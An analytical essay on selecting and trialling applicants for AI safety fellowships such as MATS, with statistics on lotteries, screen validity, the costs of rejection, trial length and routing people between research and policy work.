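*Selection and lottery in medical school admissions* reviews the evidence on whether selected students do better than those admitted by lottery and finds it inconclusive. Some studies found better grades or fewer dropouts among selected students, but many found no significant difference, and the differences seemed to shrink over the years. These results should worry anyone who runs an elaborate selection process. In some studies, people who had taken part in selection did better than people who had only entered the lottery, so willingness to go through selection may help predict performance even when the scores do not.

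A fellowship needs to admit only a few applicants by lottery, but it has to decide how far below the cutoff score they can be. Suppose a program with 2,000 applicants admits the top 100 on a test with a validity of 0.33 and fills another 20 places at random.

| Who enters the lottery | Expected gap in performance from the top 100 | Cohorts needed for a four in five chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
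| The next 100 applicants | 0.20 standard deviations | About 11 |
| The next 400 applicants | 0.33 standard deviations | 4 or 5 |

People just below the bar are the safest to admit, but their scores are so close to those of the lowest-scoring fellows that admitting them reveals little about whether the test predicts performance. A lottery across a wider range of scores would show this sooner, and would lower the expected performance of 20 people by only about another eighth of a standard deviation. Mentors shouldn't know who got in by lottery, since that could affect both their help and their ratings.

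MATS already advances some people who miss its usual bar, although it doesn't choose them at random. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 applicants in the summer 2026 round who failed to qualify on the composite score but advanced because of high coding scores. Streams ranked five of them and none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced normally. MATS concludes that the exception added clear value, but the comparison looks faulty. The average composite was 2.46 for all empirical applicants at that stage and 2.55 for the 14 high coders, but only 0.06 for the 14 lowest scorers, so some of the lowest scorers' results were probably missing or wrong. Streams ranked 19% of all the empirical applicants at that stage, and five out of 14 could exceed that rate by chance.

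Mentors' ratings of the people who got in this way would still show how well some people below the composite's bar perform. But someone chose these applicants for a particular strength, so they can't represent everyone below the bar. Choosing applicants from below the bar by lottery avoids that problem.

Following up rejected applicants requires no extra places and takes a smaller sample than following up fellows. When a program admits the top 10% on a test, the other 90% still have most of the original range of scores. A validity of 0.33 among all applicants would be about 0.28 among those rejected. To have a four in five chance of detecting it, a program would need fewer than 100 rejected applicants, compared with nearly 400 fellows.

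It is hard to find an outcome to measure for people who never joined. Comparing them with fellows would mix the effect of the test with the effect of the fellowship, as a commenter on the Yale analysis pointed out. The program should therefore compare rejected applicants with one another, for example by checking whether those with better scores publish more research over the next two years. Public records are better than a survey because people who are doing well are more likely to reply to a survey. Many applicants rejected by one fellowship join another, where a mentor sees their work for months. With the applicants' consent, the second program could also share that mentor's rating with the first.

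The program should choose its criterion before it sees the results, whatever design it uses. With 20 independent tests of useless predictors at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. MATS has several outcomes, many predictors and several cohorts, so it could easily find a pattern that is due to chance. It also changed how it graded research plans. The average grade was 78 in cohort 7, 80 in cohort 8 and 2.8 in cohort 9, so MATS can't simply combine grades from the three cohorts.

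A reasonable plan would name one main outcome, such as the quality of the fellow's final project. Two people who didn't select the fellow and haven't seen the application would grade it against a fixed rubric. The program would keep the same test and rubric for several cohorts, and decide in advance what results would lead it to change the screen. It might agree to drop a three-hour test if the whole confidence interval for its validity among applicants falls below 0.15.

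## Where to set the bar, and what a rejection shows

A program can admit someone who won't do well, or reject someone who would. A higher bar makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, so the right bar depends on how much harm each mistake does.

### Who pays for each mistake

Most mistaken admissions hurt the program. A MATS fellow receives $43,200 in stipend and computing, and takes up mentor time that could have gone to someone else. The fellow may also lose three months. A mistaken rejection mostly hurts the applicant and the field. Staff remember the fellows who struggled but seldom learn about the good researchers they rejected, so they are probably tempted to set the bar too high.

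If a program has room for everyone it wants, it should admit an applicant when

chance of doing well > cost of a place / value of a fellow who does well

The value of a place is what it adds to what the person would have achieved anyway. If a place costs $50,000 and adds $200,000 of value if the fellow succeeds, the program should accept anyone with at least a 25% chance of success. For a bootcamp place that costs $2,000 and adds $40,000, the threshold is 5%. These amounts are invented, but short, cheap programs should accept applicants who are less likely to succeed. When more applicants clear the bar than there are places, the bar has to be higher, because each person admitted displaces another.

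MATS said in 2023 that mentors' time was its tightest constraint, and that it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. The Yale student group had volunteers to spare and took the opposite view. Both positions make sense, because admitting someone used scarce mentor time at MATS but spare volunteer time at Yale.

It is hard to say how much a rejected applicant loses. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed a large grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 561 who narrowly won one. They estimate that a near miss led to about a 13% chance of leaving the NIH system for good, though some of these people may have continued their research elsewhere. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the papers by those who stayed were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared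 with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. The researchers argue that the setback itself improved the scientists' work, because the gap remained after they adjusted for less successful people dropping out. That is a surprising claim, and it rests on people who chose to stay, so it is safer to conclude that those just below the line were no worse than those just above it.

A place in a program may also add less than programs assume. New Zealand's Health Research Council funds some projects by lottery, so *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) could compare winners and losers as in a randomized trial. Winners published 0.95 times as much as losers (interval 0.67 to 1.39). The study had only 88 researchers and could have missed a sizable benefit. A fellowship may also help more than a grant because it offers mentoring as well as money.

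### How many of the best applicants a screen misses

Suppose a program ranks all its applicants on one score and admits a share p of them. If scores and later performance are normally distributed with correlation r, the share of all applicants who are both admitted and among the best p in performance is

p² + ∫₀ʳ exp(−c²/(1 + t)) / (2π√(1 − t²)) dt

where c is the cutoff in standard deviations. The first term is what random selection would achieve, and the integral is what the screen adds. Dividing the total by p gives the share of the best applicants who get in. The table applies this to the MATS round, with 126 offers among 2,203 applicants.

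| Validity of the screen | Admitted, of the 126 best applicants | Rejected, of the 126 best | Chance that a rejected applicant is one of the 126 best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 7 | 119 | 5.7% |
| 0.33 | 21 (16.8%) | 105 | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 32 (25.7%) | 94 | 4.5% |

A validity of 0.5 would be very good for a whole selection process, and it would still miss about three-quarters of the best people.

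If "doing well" means something less demanding, such as performing in the better half of applicants, there would be few mistaken admissions. With a validity of 0.5, about 110 of the 126 people admitted would meet that standard. The program would reject about 990 people who also meet it, but with only 126 places, it would have to reject 975 such people even if its test were perfect. Most capable applicants who are rejected therefore miss out because there are too few places, and a better test would hardly help them.

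### What a rejection tells the applicant

At a validity of 0.5, a rejection lowers an applicant's chance of being among the best 5.7% only from 5.7% to 4.5%. It multiplies the odds by about 0.78, so someone with good reason to put their chance at 30% beforehand should lower it only to 25%.

Applicants can learn more if they know where they fell in the ranking.

| What the applicant knows | Chance of being among the best 5.7% |
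|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5.7% |
| Rejected, validity 0.5 | 4.5% |
| Among the 63 people just below the cutoff, validity 0.5 | 16% |
| In the lower half of scores, validity 0.5 | 1.5% |
| In the lower half of scores on a form with a validity of 0.2 | 3.9% |
| Rejected by five programs whose errors are unrelated, validity 0.5 each | 1.8% |

A near miss is good news because it nearly triples the applicant's chance. An early rejection is worse news than a late one if the early screen is accurate, but early screens are often just forms. At MATS, most early rejections depended on a language model's grades, which may not predict research performance well.

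Five rejections would be fairly strong evidence if the programs made independent mistakes. If all five made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 4.5%, as it was after one rejection. The actual chance must lie between these two cases. When someone sends the same weak essay to five programs, the rejections are better evidence of a weak essay than of low aptitude.

Detailed feedback can justify a bigger change of mind. If two graders independently point out that an experiment had no control condition, the applicant has found a specific gap in their knowledge, which they can probably close. A program that can't write comments for everyone could at least tell applicants which stage they reached and roughly where they scored.

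Many people who apply to MATS again do well. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants in summer 2026, compared with 6.2% of the 1,633 first-timers. Nearly half of the applicants that streams ranked had applied before.

Judging by MATS's own figures, slightly more than half of this gap arose during the streams' review, although MATS attributes most of it to the earlier stages. Among empirical applicants, returning ones were about 1.6 times as likely as the others to reach mentor review, and those who reached it were about 1.8 times as likely to be ranked by a stream (25.9% against 14.6%). The two groups had almost the same composite scores by then (2.51 and 2.44), which means that mentors saw something in the returning applicants that the composite did not measure.

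Another year of work, a better choice of stream or a mentor who remembered them might have helped the people who reapplied. These figures can't show that reapplying would help everyone, because people who came close the first time are probably more likely to try again. The application form asked only whether people had applied before, and the analysis recommends also recording when they applied and the outcome. Still, a rejection from MATS is clearly a poor reason not to apply again.

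### Ranking, floors and lotteries

A program can admit the top-ranked applicants, admit everyone above a minimum score, or draw lots among those above it. Here is how these rules would work for 2,203 applicants and a screen with a validity of 0.5.

| Rule | Places | Admitted, of the 126 best applicants | Average performance, in standard deviations above the applicant mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the top 126 | 126 | 32 | 1.00 |
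| Take the top 63, then draw 63 from the next 126 | 126 | 31 | 0.97 |
| Draw 126 from the top fifth | 126 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Admit the whole top fifth | 441 | 72 | 0.70 |

With a fixed number of places, ranking gives the best expected result whenever the score has any validity. Some evidence suggests that scores remain useful below the usual cutoff. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference had rejected. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing those with the best average review scores would have given later citations 6.6 percentile points higher than drawing at random from the rejected papers. Citation records were missing for three in ten of the papers, and findings about papers may not apply to people, but the result suggests that a program with a few extra places should usually go down its list.

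Some funders let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the panel. Wang found that choosing papers where one score stood out above the others did no better than a lottery. But the study had no data on reviewers using this power, and a mentor may know something that isn't in the file. MATS lists 14 people who failed to qualify at Stage 2 after one mentor, Neel Nanda, had already trained them. Streams ranked eight of them. Nanda runs a separate selection process and may have done much of this ranking himself, so the rankings are evidence that he still wanted them, not that they did well.

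A minimum score saves reviewers from reading applications that have almost no chance. MATS recommends rejecting everyone below roughly the 30th to 40th percentile of composite scores among empirical applicants at mentor review, saying that streams almost never ranked people from the lowest tenths. The table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* doesn't support this. Streams ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the second, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. A minimum at the 40th percentile would have removed 33 of the 130 people that streams ranked. The rates vary so erratically between tenths that some of the percentiles may be wrong.

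MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* shows a smoother pattern across all 1,683 empirical applicants. Streams ranked 0.9% of the lowest-scoring fifth and 28.7% of the highest, but most low scorers never reached a stream. Among applicants who did, streams ranked 3 of about 55 from the lowest fifth, 19 of about 205 from the next two fifths combined, and 97 of 337 from the highest. Low scorers were much less likely to be ranked, but a program that rejected them all would lose some people its mentors wanted. These low scorers had reached the streams by other routes, such as another track, so they may have been stronger than their composite scores suggest.

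The Yale group adopted a different sort of floor after finding that its interview scores didn't predict engagement. It planned to accept everyone who completed the application, came to the interview, could commit the time and said nothing flatly opposed to the ideas of the course. With six volunteer facilitators, it had room for 30 people. Anyone who met these conditions but couldn't get a place would be guaranteed one in a later cohort if they reapplied. In the end, the group admitted everyone it interviewed. A floor like this suits courses that can add discussion groups, but a fellowship with 100 mentors would soon run out of mentors.

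Lotteries have become common in research funding. According to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), funders typically accept the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots among the rest, often to save reviewers' time. The Swiss National Science Foundation limits the draw to proposals it can't tell apart in quality. It estimates each proposal's rank with a margin of uncertainty, and enters the proposal in the lottery if that margin overlaps the funding line (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021, *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*).

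Decisions near the line are unreliable. Wang cites an Australian analysis in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out on funding if different reviewers had scored them. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes NIH data in which reviewers' scores could identify the top 2% of proposals but barely predicted which of the next 18% would succeed. Range restriction would make even a good score less predictive within such a narrow band, so programs can still use scores but needn't agonize over close decisions.

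The usual objection to lotteries is that they are unfair. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that when every proposal above a threshold has the same chance, a clearly stronger one can lose to a weaker one. Cousens (2019), in *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?*, also fears that lotteries would lead people to write worse applications, but Gigerenzer and colleagues report pilot studies in which applicants spent just as long on their applications. In a survey of 126 applicants to the New Zealand scheme, 63% found a lottery acceptable for exploratory grants, but only 40% favored it for other kinds.

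A lottery may also attract different people. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications for its small research grants rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round after the Academy began drawing lots among those that passed a quality check. Researchers of Asian heritage's share of awards rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so most of the change came from who applied. The Academy doesn't yet know how the research turned out.

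For a fellowship, choosing by lottery from the whole top fifth of applicants would lose about a third of the gain from taking the 126 highest scorers. A lottery among only those near the cutoff would lose almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations). It would also save staff many hours of arguing over applicants they can't tell apart, and rejected applicants would know that luck had played a part.

### If a few people produce most of the impact

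People often defend a high bar by saying that a handful of researchers produce most of the value. Research output is very uneven. *Does Quantity Make a Difference?* (2015) found that the most productive 6.3% of researchers produced 37% of papers and 53% of the most cited 1%. In *Top performers and top journals* (2026), the top tenth of authors often produced more than half of a discipline's output. In many ordinary jobs, the top tenth produce only about a quarter of the output, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021).

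These figures look back at people who have already succeeded. 80,000 Hours notes that a lottery also has a few big winners, whom nobody could have picked beforehand. Senior positions, early fame and papers with many authors also make output more uneven than ability. Good work also comes from outside the top group. *Are the authors of highly cited articles also the most productive ones?* (2018) found that in mathematics and computer science, the most productive scientists contributed to 55.6% of highly cited articles and everyone else contributed to 55.8%, because some articles had authors from both groups.

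Skewed output makes good selection more valuable, and 80,000 Hours is right to recommend spending heavily on it. But that doesn't mean programs should admit fewer people. Suppose MATS used a screen with a validity of 0.5 and halved its intake from 126 to 63. About 20 of the best 126 applicants would get in, instead of 32. The average fellow would be better, but the field would lose a dozen of the strongest applicants.

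Now suppose the best 126 applicants would produce half of all applicants' output. If the program admitted the whole top fifth, the 315 extra people would on average produce about 60% as much as the first 126. The extra places would be worth paying for if an average fellow in the smaller program was worth more than about 1.7 times the cost of a place. This assumes that the program can find good mentors for everyone, which may be the hardest part. If it can't, it should admit only as many people as its mentors have time for and tell those who just missed the bar to apply again.

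## Running a trial and reading its result

Trials take much longer and cost much more than work tests, so a program can offer them only to people who did well on its earlier screens. But they let supervisors see weeks of ordinary work, including what people do when their first attempt fails.

### What a few hours can't show

A work test comes with a question, but researchers have to find their own questions, notice when one is unproductive and ask for help before they waste a week. A supervisor can assess this independence only by leaving someone alone for several days and then asking how they spent the time.

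Measuring how fast someone learns takes two similar tasks several weeks apart. Suppose one fellow needs 20 hours to reproduce a published result in the first week and another needs 40. In the sixth week, the first fellow reproduces a similar result in 15 hours and the second does it in 10. The second fellow was learning much faster, but a test at the start would have favored the first, who had probably practiced more.

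A supervisor can also comment on a draft and see what changes in the next one. Some people correct only the passages the supervisor marked, while others look for the same mistake in the rest of the document.

Even a short test can reveal that someone dislikes the work. *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (Hunt, 2021) reports that some candidates withdrew from Open Philanthropy's hiring process because they found a work test boring or unpleasant, which Hunt considers a good thing. But enjoying a three-hour test doesn't show that a person will still want to do the work after a month of failed experiments.

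### Open Philanthropy's three-month trial

In 2018, Open Philanthropy was hiring research analysts for work such as evaluating its past grants. Applicants who passed a résumé screen took three paid work tests at home and then had an interview. Some of the tests came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years. Muehlhauser writes that staff found these fair and informative but not very similar to the job. A new test that simulated evaluating a grant was closer to the job but may have favored people who already knew certain ideas. Staff had expected this problem but didn't have time to develop a better test.

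Twelve people began a three-month trial that September. Nearly all evaluated the impact of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare program, and each also did at least one project that suited their likely specialty. Open Philanthropy hired four of them. It hired a fifth person without a trial because their work tests were outstanding.

In most cases, Open Philanthropy's staff didn't feel they had a good idea of who would fit the job until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that they could get one much sooner than four to six weeks in. This was partly because of the tests and partly because Open Philanthropy had never done much of this work before, so it couldn't show people a finished example or tell them exactly what good work would look like. Trialists were unsure how staff would judge them, and they found the trial more stressful than staff had realized. The organization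 decided not to run another trial of that size any time soon, and planned instead to try out fewer people each year, with a program tailored to each.

The two-month figure is when staff felt confident, which may not be when their judgments became accurate. Their impressions after three weeks might have been nearly as good. A program can check this by having supervisors record a rating every two weeks and comparing the early ratings with how people perform once hired.

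### Neel Nanda's two stages

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and mentors MATS fellows, tries out many people briefly and a few at length. Applicants first spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned. About 32 of them enter a five-week online phase, and about eight of those continue to a twelve-week in-person fellowship. Nanda used these numbers in 2025 and kept them for summer 2026. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists the dates as February 2 to March 6 for the online phase and June 1 to August 21 for the fellowship.

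The first three weeks online are part-time and mostly unstructured. Participants choose what to read and which small projects to try, which also tests their independence. In the last two weeks, they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint, which largely determines who continues. Those who continue also work in pairs, usually toward a paper, and each pair meets Nanda for 90 minutes a week.

The process seems able to find people whose résumés would not have stood out. In cohort 8, five of Nanda's eight fellows had little interpretability experience, and several were doing well by the middle of the program. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of sprint performance with later research, and with eight fellows in a cohort, collecting enough data would take years. Working in pairs also makes the result harder to interpret, because a strong partner can make up for a weak one.

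MATS reports that 30 people entered the online phase in winter 2023–24 and ten continued. Another 14 took part as auditors, knowing they couldn't continue. MATS considers their interest a sign that the phase is worthwhile even for people who don't continue. But as far as MATS knows, none of the 14 completed the sprint. People apparently value the lectures and reading groups for their own sake, but may do the sprint, the hardest and most revealing part, mainly because it could win them a place.

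### Cost, information and what people leave with

| | Open Philanthropy, 2018 | Nanda's online phase |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | About 32 |
| Length | Three months in person | Five weeks, two of them full-time |
| Continued | 4 | About 8 |
| Pay | Salary, health insurance and help with housing | $4,200 to $4,800 |
| What people who left received | Three months' severance pay | The stipend, a research project and sometimes another mentor |

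Open Philanthropy paid 36 months of salary during the trial. If all eight people it didn't hire received severance, it paid another 24 months, for a total of 60 months, or 15 for each person hired from the trial. That doesn't include the time staff spent supervising and grading.

Nanda's online phase is much cheaper. According to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the winter 2026 program, people who leave after this phase receive $4,800 for it, and those who continue receive $4,200. With 24 leaving and eight continuing, the stipends total about $149,000, or $18,600 for each fellow selected. Kidd, a co-director of MATS, puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. At that rate, full fellowships for all 32 people would cost about $1.3 million, while the online phase for all 32 and full fellowships for the eight selected cost about $475,000.

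Open Philanthropy saw several times as much work from each person as Nanda does, yet its staff took longer to decide. Nanda's decision is easier because he has supervised dozens of papers of the kind his fellows will write, and he shows applicants examples of successful write-ups, so both sides know what good work looks like. A wrong choice also wastes only a twelve-week place, whereas Open Philanthropy was choosing permanent staff. An organization that understands a job well can probably learn enough about a candidate in a few weeks, but one that is still defining the job should expect to need about two months.

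People who don't continue can still benefit. Open Philanthropy offered to put some of its strongest unsuccessful applicants in touch with other employers. In cohort 8, five people whom Nanda didn't select found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part, and he helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. MATS's *Summer 2026* says another mentor, Arthur Conmy, would interview people from the sprint whom Nanda couldn't take. Jay Bailey, who wasn't selected in an earlier year, said the process helped clarify whether to pursue interpretability long term. MATS published that comment as a testimonial, so it may not be typical.

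### Learning one's aptitude by doing the work

The best evidence that people learn what they are good at by trying it comes from universities. Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner's *A Major in Science?* followed 655 students at Berea College in Kentucky, surveying them just before their first year and then about twelve times a year. At the start, 19.8% thought they would most likely get a degree in science or mathematics, a larger share than for any other group of subjects, but only 7.4% completed one.

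The main reason was that students had overestimated how well they would do in science. Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner add in *Math or Science?* that they lowered their expectations because they found they had less ability than they had thought, not because they were unwilling to work hard.

The students learned about their ability in science mainly by taking science classes, but they learned a good deal about their ability in other subjects from classes outside those subjects. If AI safety research is like science in this way, people will learn little about their aptitude for it from good grades in other fields, and they will have to do some safety research to find out.

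Few graduates who had expected to major in something else switched to science, fewer than to any other group of subjects. Some of those who didn't switch might have been good at science, but they were unlikely to find out without taking the classes. Trying science doesn't seem to have made people more likely to drop out of college, since 33.5% of those who expected to major in it dropped out, compared with 37.5% of all students.

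Berea mainly serves students from low-income families, who may know less than others about what college work is like. The study also measured grades, which reward different skills from research. But unusually, it recorded students' expectations before they began, so it doesn't depend on their memories.

*Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud, 2009) compared English students, who choose a field before they apply to university, with Scottish students, who usually study several fields for two years before specializing. If courses mainly taught skills, Scottish graduates should have been more willing to take a job outside their field, because they had less specialized training to lose. But they should have chosen better and switched less if courses also showed students what suited them.

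Malamud found that Scottish graduates were about 6 percentage points less likely than English graduates to take a job unrelated to their degree (about 42% of Scottish graduates did). The rate did not clearly differ between England and Wales, where students also specialize early, or between people with graduate degrees from England and Scotland, which are specialized in both countries. These checks make it more likely that the timing of specialization caused the difference, although the main comparison involves only two countries.

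A wrong first choice may not do lasting damage. Malamud found in *Breadth vs. Depth* that graduates who switched to an unrelated occupation earned less at first, but their wages grew faster and caught up after several years. This is a reason for programs to let people try more than one kind of work before they commit, even if they get less practice in each.

People may still draw the wrong conclusion from a trial. Laboratory experiments conflict on whether people pay more attention to good news about their ability than to bad news. Kruger and Dunning's weakest students kept their high estimates even after grading their classmates' tests. The Berea students did lower their expectations, perhaps because they kept getting grades, which are harder to explain away than a classmate's better work.

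A program should therefore tell participants plainly how they did. This will be good news for many of them. In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors tended to rate fellows' technical depth and breadth of knowledge higher than the fellows rated their own. The mentors may have been generous, but fellows who get no feedback have only their own lower ratings.

### Planning a trial

A program that has supervised the work before could start with two full-time weeks and offer a longer trial to the people who do best. If a program hasn't, its staff should do the work themselves first. Even one finished example gives participants something to aim for, and staff will learn which instructions are unclear by making it. Open Philanthropy now pays people to try out its work tests before applicants take them, and Hunt says some tests went through several versions over a year.

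Participants should all do one standard task early on so that the program can compare them. Someone who hasn't worked with them can grade it without knowing whose work it is. Each person can then do a project that suits the role they are likely to take. Open Philanthropy used this combination and there was still confusion, so people also need to know how much each project counts.

The program should write its criteria before the trial starts and give them to participants on the first day. The criteria should be specific enough that both sides know what to look for, such as "By week six, can propose an experiment, run it and explain what would have changed the conclusion." "Shows research potential" is too vague. As with a work test, participants should predict how they will do and later compare the prediction with the result. The Berea students were too sure of what would happen to them.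 If their confidence had been justified, they would have given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 43%, but they gave them only 31%.

The program should also fix the decision date in advance. Halfway through, the supervisor should tell each person whether they would get an offer if the trial ended that day, and what would change the answer. This gives people time to improve or to start looking elsewhere.

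Severance pay matters most when the trial has taken people out of the job market. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, by a former fellow, advises people with weak credentials to work on their project instead of applying for jobs, because a good reference from their mentor is worth more. Someone who follows this advice and isn't kept on will finish with no applications under way. If a trial lasts months and requires people to leave a job or move, the program should budget for at least a month's severance pay. It should also promise everyone a factual reference describing what they did, and introduce them to other employers or mentors where it honestly can.

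### When another month is worth its cost

Another month is useful only if it might change the decision. Malamud's model of how students learn from courses includes a standard formula that also works for trials. Suppose aptitude varies among trialists with a variance of σ₀², and each month of work gives an independent estimate of a person's aptitude with an error variance of σ². The variance that remains after n months is

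1 / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

We can measure aptitude in standard deviations among trialists, so that σ₀² is 1, and assume σ² is 3. The correlation between the evidence and aptitude is then 0.5 after one month and 0.71 after three.

Let s be the square root of the amount by which one more month reduces the remaining variance. This is how far the month will typically move the program's estimate of the person. If the current estimate is a distance d from the hiring bar, the expected gain from waiting a month is

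s·φ(d/s) − d·(1 − Φ(d/s))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the share of the curve below that point. Suppose a standard deviation of aptitude is worth $100,000 over the time a person stays in the job.

| Month the program is considering | Correlation of the evidence so far with aptitude | Value if the person is exactly at the bar | Value if the person is 0.3 standard deviations from it |
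|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.50 | $15,500 | $4,900 |
| Third | 0.63 | $12,600 | $2,900 |
| Fourth | 0.71 | $10,700 | $1,800 |
| Fifth | 0.76 | $9,200 | $1,100 |

If a month costs $10,000 after subtracting the value of the person's work, the program should pay for a fourth month for someone exactly at the bar, but not a fifth. For someone 0.3 standard deviations above or below the bar, even a second month isn't worth paying for, because it probably won't change the decision. If a standard deviation were worth $300,000, a second month would be worth paying for with that person, but a third wouldn't.

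All these amounts are assumptions, but the value of waiting always falls quickly as people get further from the bar. A program should therefore decide clear cases early and extend the trial only for the people closest to the bar. To keep the stopping date meaningful, it could announce at the start that it may offer one extra month, and on what grounds.

### How trials go wrong

Both trials put people under stress. Some participants in Nanda's online phase find it very stressful to know that only about a quarter will continue. Unclear criteria make this worse, because people who don't know what counts may try to excel at everything. Separating support from assessment helps, because otherwise fellows who are struggling have a reason to hide it. MATS has a community manager whom fellows can talk to about their mental health or a conflict with their mentor, and it tries to keep what they say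 from the people who evaluate them.

Trials also exclude people who can't leave a job or move away from their family for three months. Hunt acknowledges that Open Philanthropy's long process doesn't work for some people who need a job soon, and that good candidates sometimes accept another offer before it ends. An online phase with only two full-time weeks is easier to combine with a job, since some people can take the time as vacation. But most of Nanda's live sessions are between 5 and 8 p.m. in Britain, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia.

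MATS lets exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities work 20 hours a week instead of 40. Those who need a J-1 visa to come to the United States can do this only remotely or from the UK. A program that allows half-time trials should give half-time participants twice as many weeks before judging them, because they will seem slow if everyone is compared after the same number of weeks.

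Low pay excludes people too, and surveys of participants won't show how many. MATS alumni said they would have joined for $2,160 a month on average, but MATS points out that anyone for whom the stipend was too low would never have become an alumnus. MATS cut its stipend to $4,800 a month for winter 2023–24, which let it admit about 18 more people. In the same round, 15 people took part in Nanda's online phase without a stipend because MATS had run out of money for them. Some equally able people presumably couldn't afford to do that.

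The hardest mistake to notice is crediting or blaming a fellow for the effects of their mentoring. MATS says its mentors differ in how closely they direct a project and how often they meet fellows. In winter 2023–24, fellows reported a median of two hours of mentor contact a week and a mean of three, so some got far more attention than others. A fellow whose mentor plans every experiment may produce an excellent paper without showing any independence. Another may get stuck for weeks on a problem that a more available mentor would have solved in ten minutes.

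A longer trial with the same mentor doesn't solve this. In the example above, suppose that a third of the error in each month's evidence comes from the mentor and is the same every month. Evidence from three months with one mentor would then have a correlation of 0.61 with aptitude, instead of 0.71. One month with each of two mentors would give a slightly higher correlation, 0.63, and take a month less.

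Many programs can't find a second mentor for everyone, but someone else can still observe the work. MATS has research managers, who meet most fellows every week to discuss their progress and what is holding them up. When MATS first tried this, the mentor Ethan Perez said the managers' notes gave him almost all the value of his own one-on-one meetings. The program could ask the manager to rate each fellow before seeing the mentor's rating. If the manager and mentor disagree, or if several of one mentor's fellows are struggling, the program should offer a short project with someone else before concluding that a fellow lacks aptitude.

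Supervisors may also find it hard to turn away someone they have worked with for three months. MATS reports that more than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one. Most of them may deserve it, since MATS selects its fellows carefully and the weakest may not apply. But a program that passes nearly everyone should check whether its mentors would ever say no. It could ask them before the trial starts what result would lead them to end it, and then hold them to their answer.

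## Routing people between technical research and policy work

Someone who does badly in a research trial may have little aptitude for any AI safety work, or may be better suited to policy work, which the trial gave them no chance to try.

Personnel psychologists use "classification" to mean routing and "selection" to mean deciding who is good enough. According to Thorndike, interest in classification grew during the Second World War, when every branch of the US military had tests meant for it. Brogden began publishing on the mathematics of classification in 1946.

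A small example shows why the two decisions can come apart. Suppose Ana and Ben would produce these amounts of value per year:

| | Technical research | Policy work |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 |
| Ben | 8 | 3 |

Ana has an absolute advantage in both jobs, since she is better than Ben at each. She is better at research than at policy, but if each field has only one place, she should take the policy job. Together they then produce 17 points, compared with 13 if they swap jobs. Ana has a comparative advantage in policy because moving there from research lowers her output by 1 point, while it would lower Ben's by 5. If research had two places, both should do research and produce 18. The best job for a person can therefore depend on who else is available and how many places there are.

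### What routing gains

*Efficiency of Classification as a Function of Number of Jobs* (Brogden, 1959) calculates how much an organization gains by matching people to jobs. The derivation for two jobs is only a few lines long.

Suppose a program predicts each person's performance in two roles, with a validity of R for both. If performance in each role has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the predictions have a standard deviation of R. Let r be the correlation between the two predictions. Everyone goes to the role with the higher prediction. The larger of two numbers a and b equals

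(a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

Across everyone, the first term averages zero, which is what random assignment would achieve. The difference a − b has a standard deviation of R√(2(1 − r)), and the average size of a normal variable, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Halving this gives

gain from routing = R√((1 − r)/π)

At a validity of 0.4, routing gains 0.12 standard deviations if the predictions correlate at 0.7, and 0.20 if they correlate at 0.2. *Building a Joint-Service Classification Research Roadmap* (Campbell and Russell, 1994) explains that the gain also grows with the number of jobs. Choosing among five jobs gains about twice as much as choosing between two, and choosing among thirteen about three times as much. The formula assumes that every prediction is equally valid, that every pair of predictions has the same correlation, and that no job runs out of places.

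Screening at MATS's selection ratio raises expected performance by about 0.80 standard deviations at the same validity, four to six times as much as routing does. But screening raises the performance only of people in the program, while routing can also help those the program turns away. If a quarter of the 2,077 applicants who got no offer from MATS in summer 2026 followed advice that raised their expected performance by 0.1 standard deviations, the total gain would be about half of the gain from screening across the 126 people with offers.

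The figure of 0.1 takes into account that people don't choose roles at random. The gain is proportional to validity, so someone who predicts their own performance in each role with a validity of 0.2 already gets half the benefit of a program's predictions at 0.4. The program's advice then adds only 0.06 to 0.10.

The advice will also often be wrong. If predictions for the two roles correlate with each other as closely as actual performance in them does, predictions with a validity of 0.4 identify the better role for about 63% of people. A program should therefore present its advice as modestly improving a person's odds of choosing the better role.

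### Why general tests route people badly

A test of general ability can be excellent for selecting people but almost useless for assigning them to jobs, because it predicts that the same people will do well in every job. Campbell and Russell describe an analysis of data from Project A, a large US Army study of job performance. The Army's aptitude tests predicted performance well, but an equation built for one job predicted performance in other jobs nearly as well.

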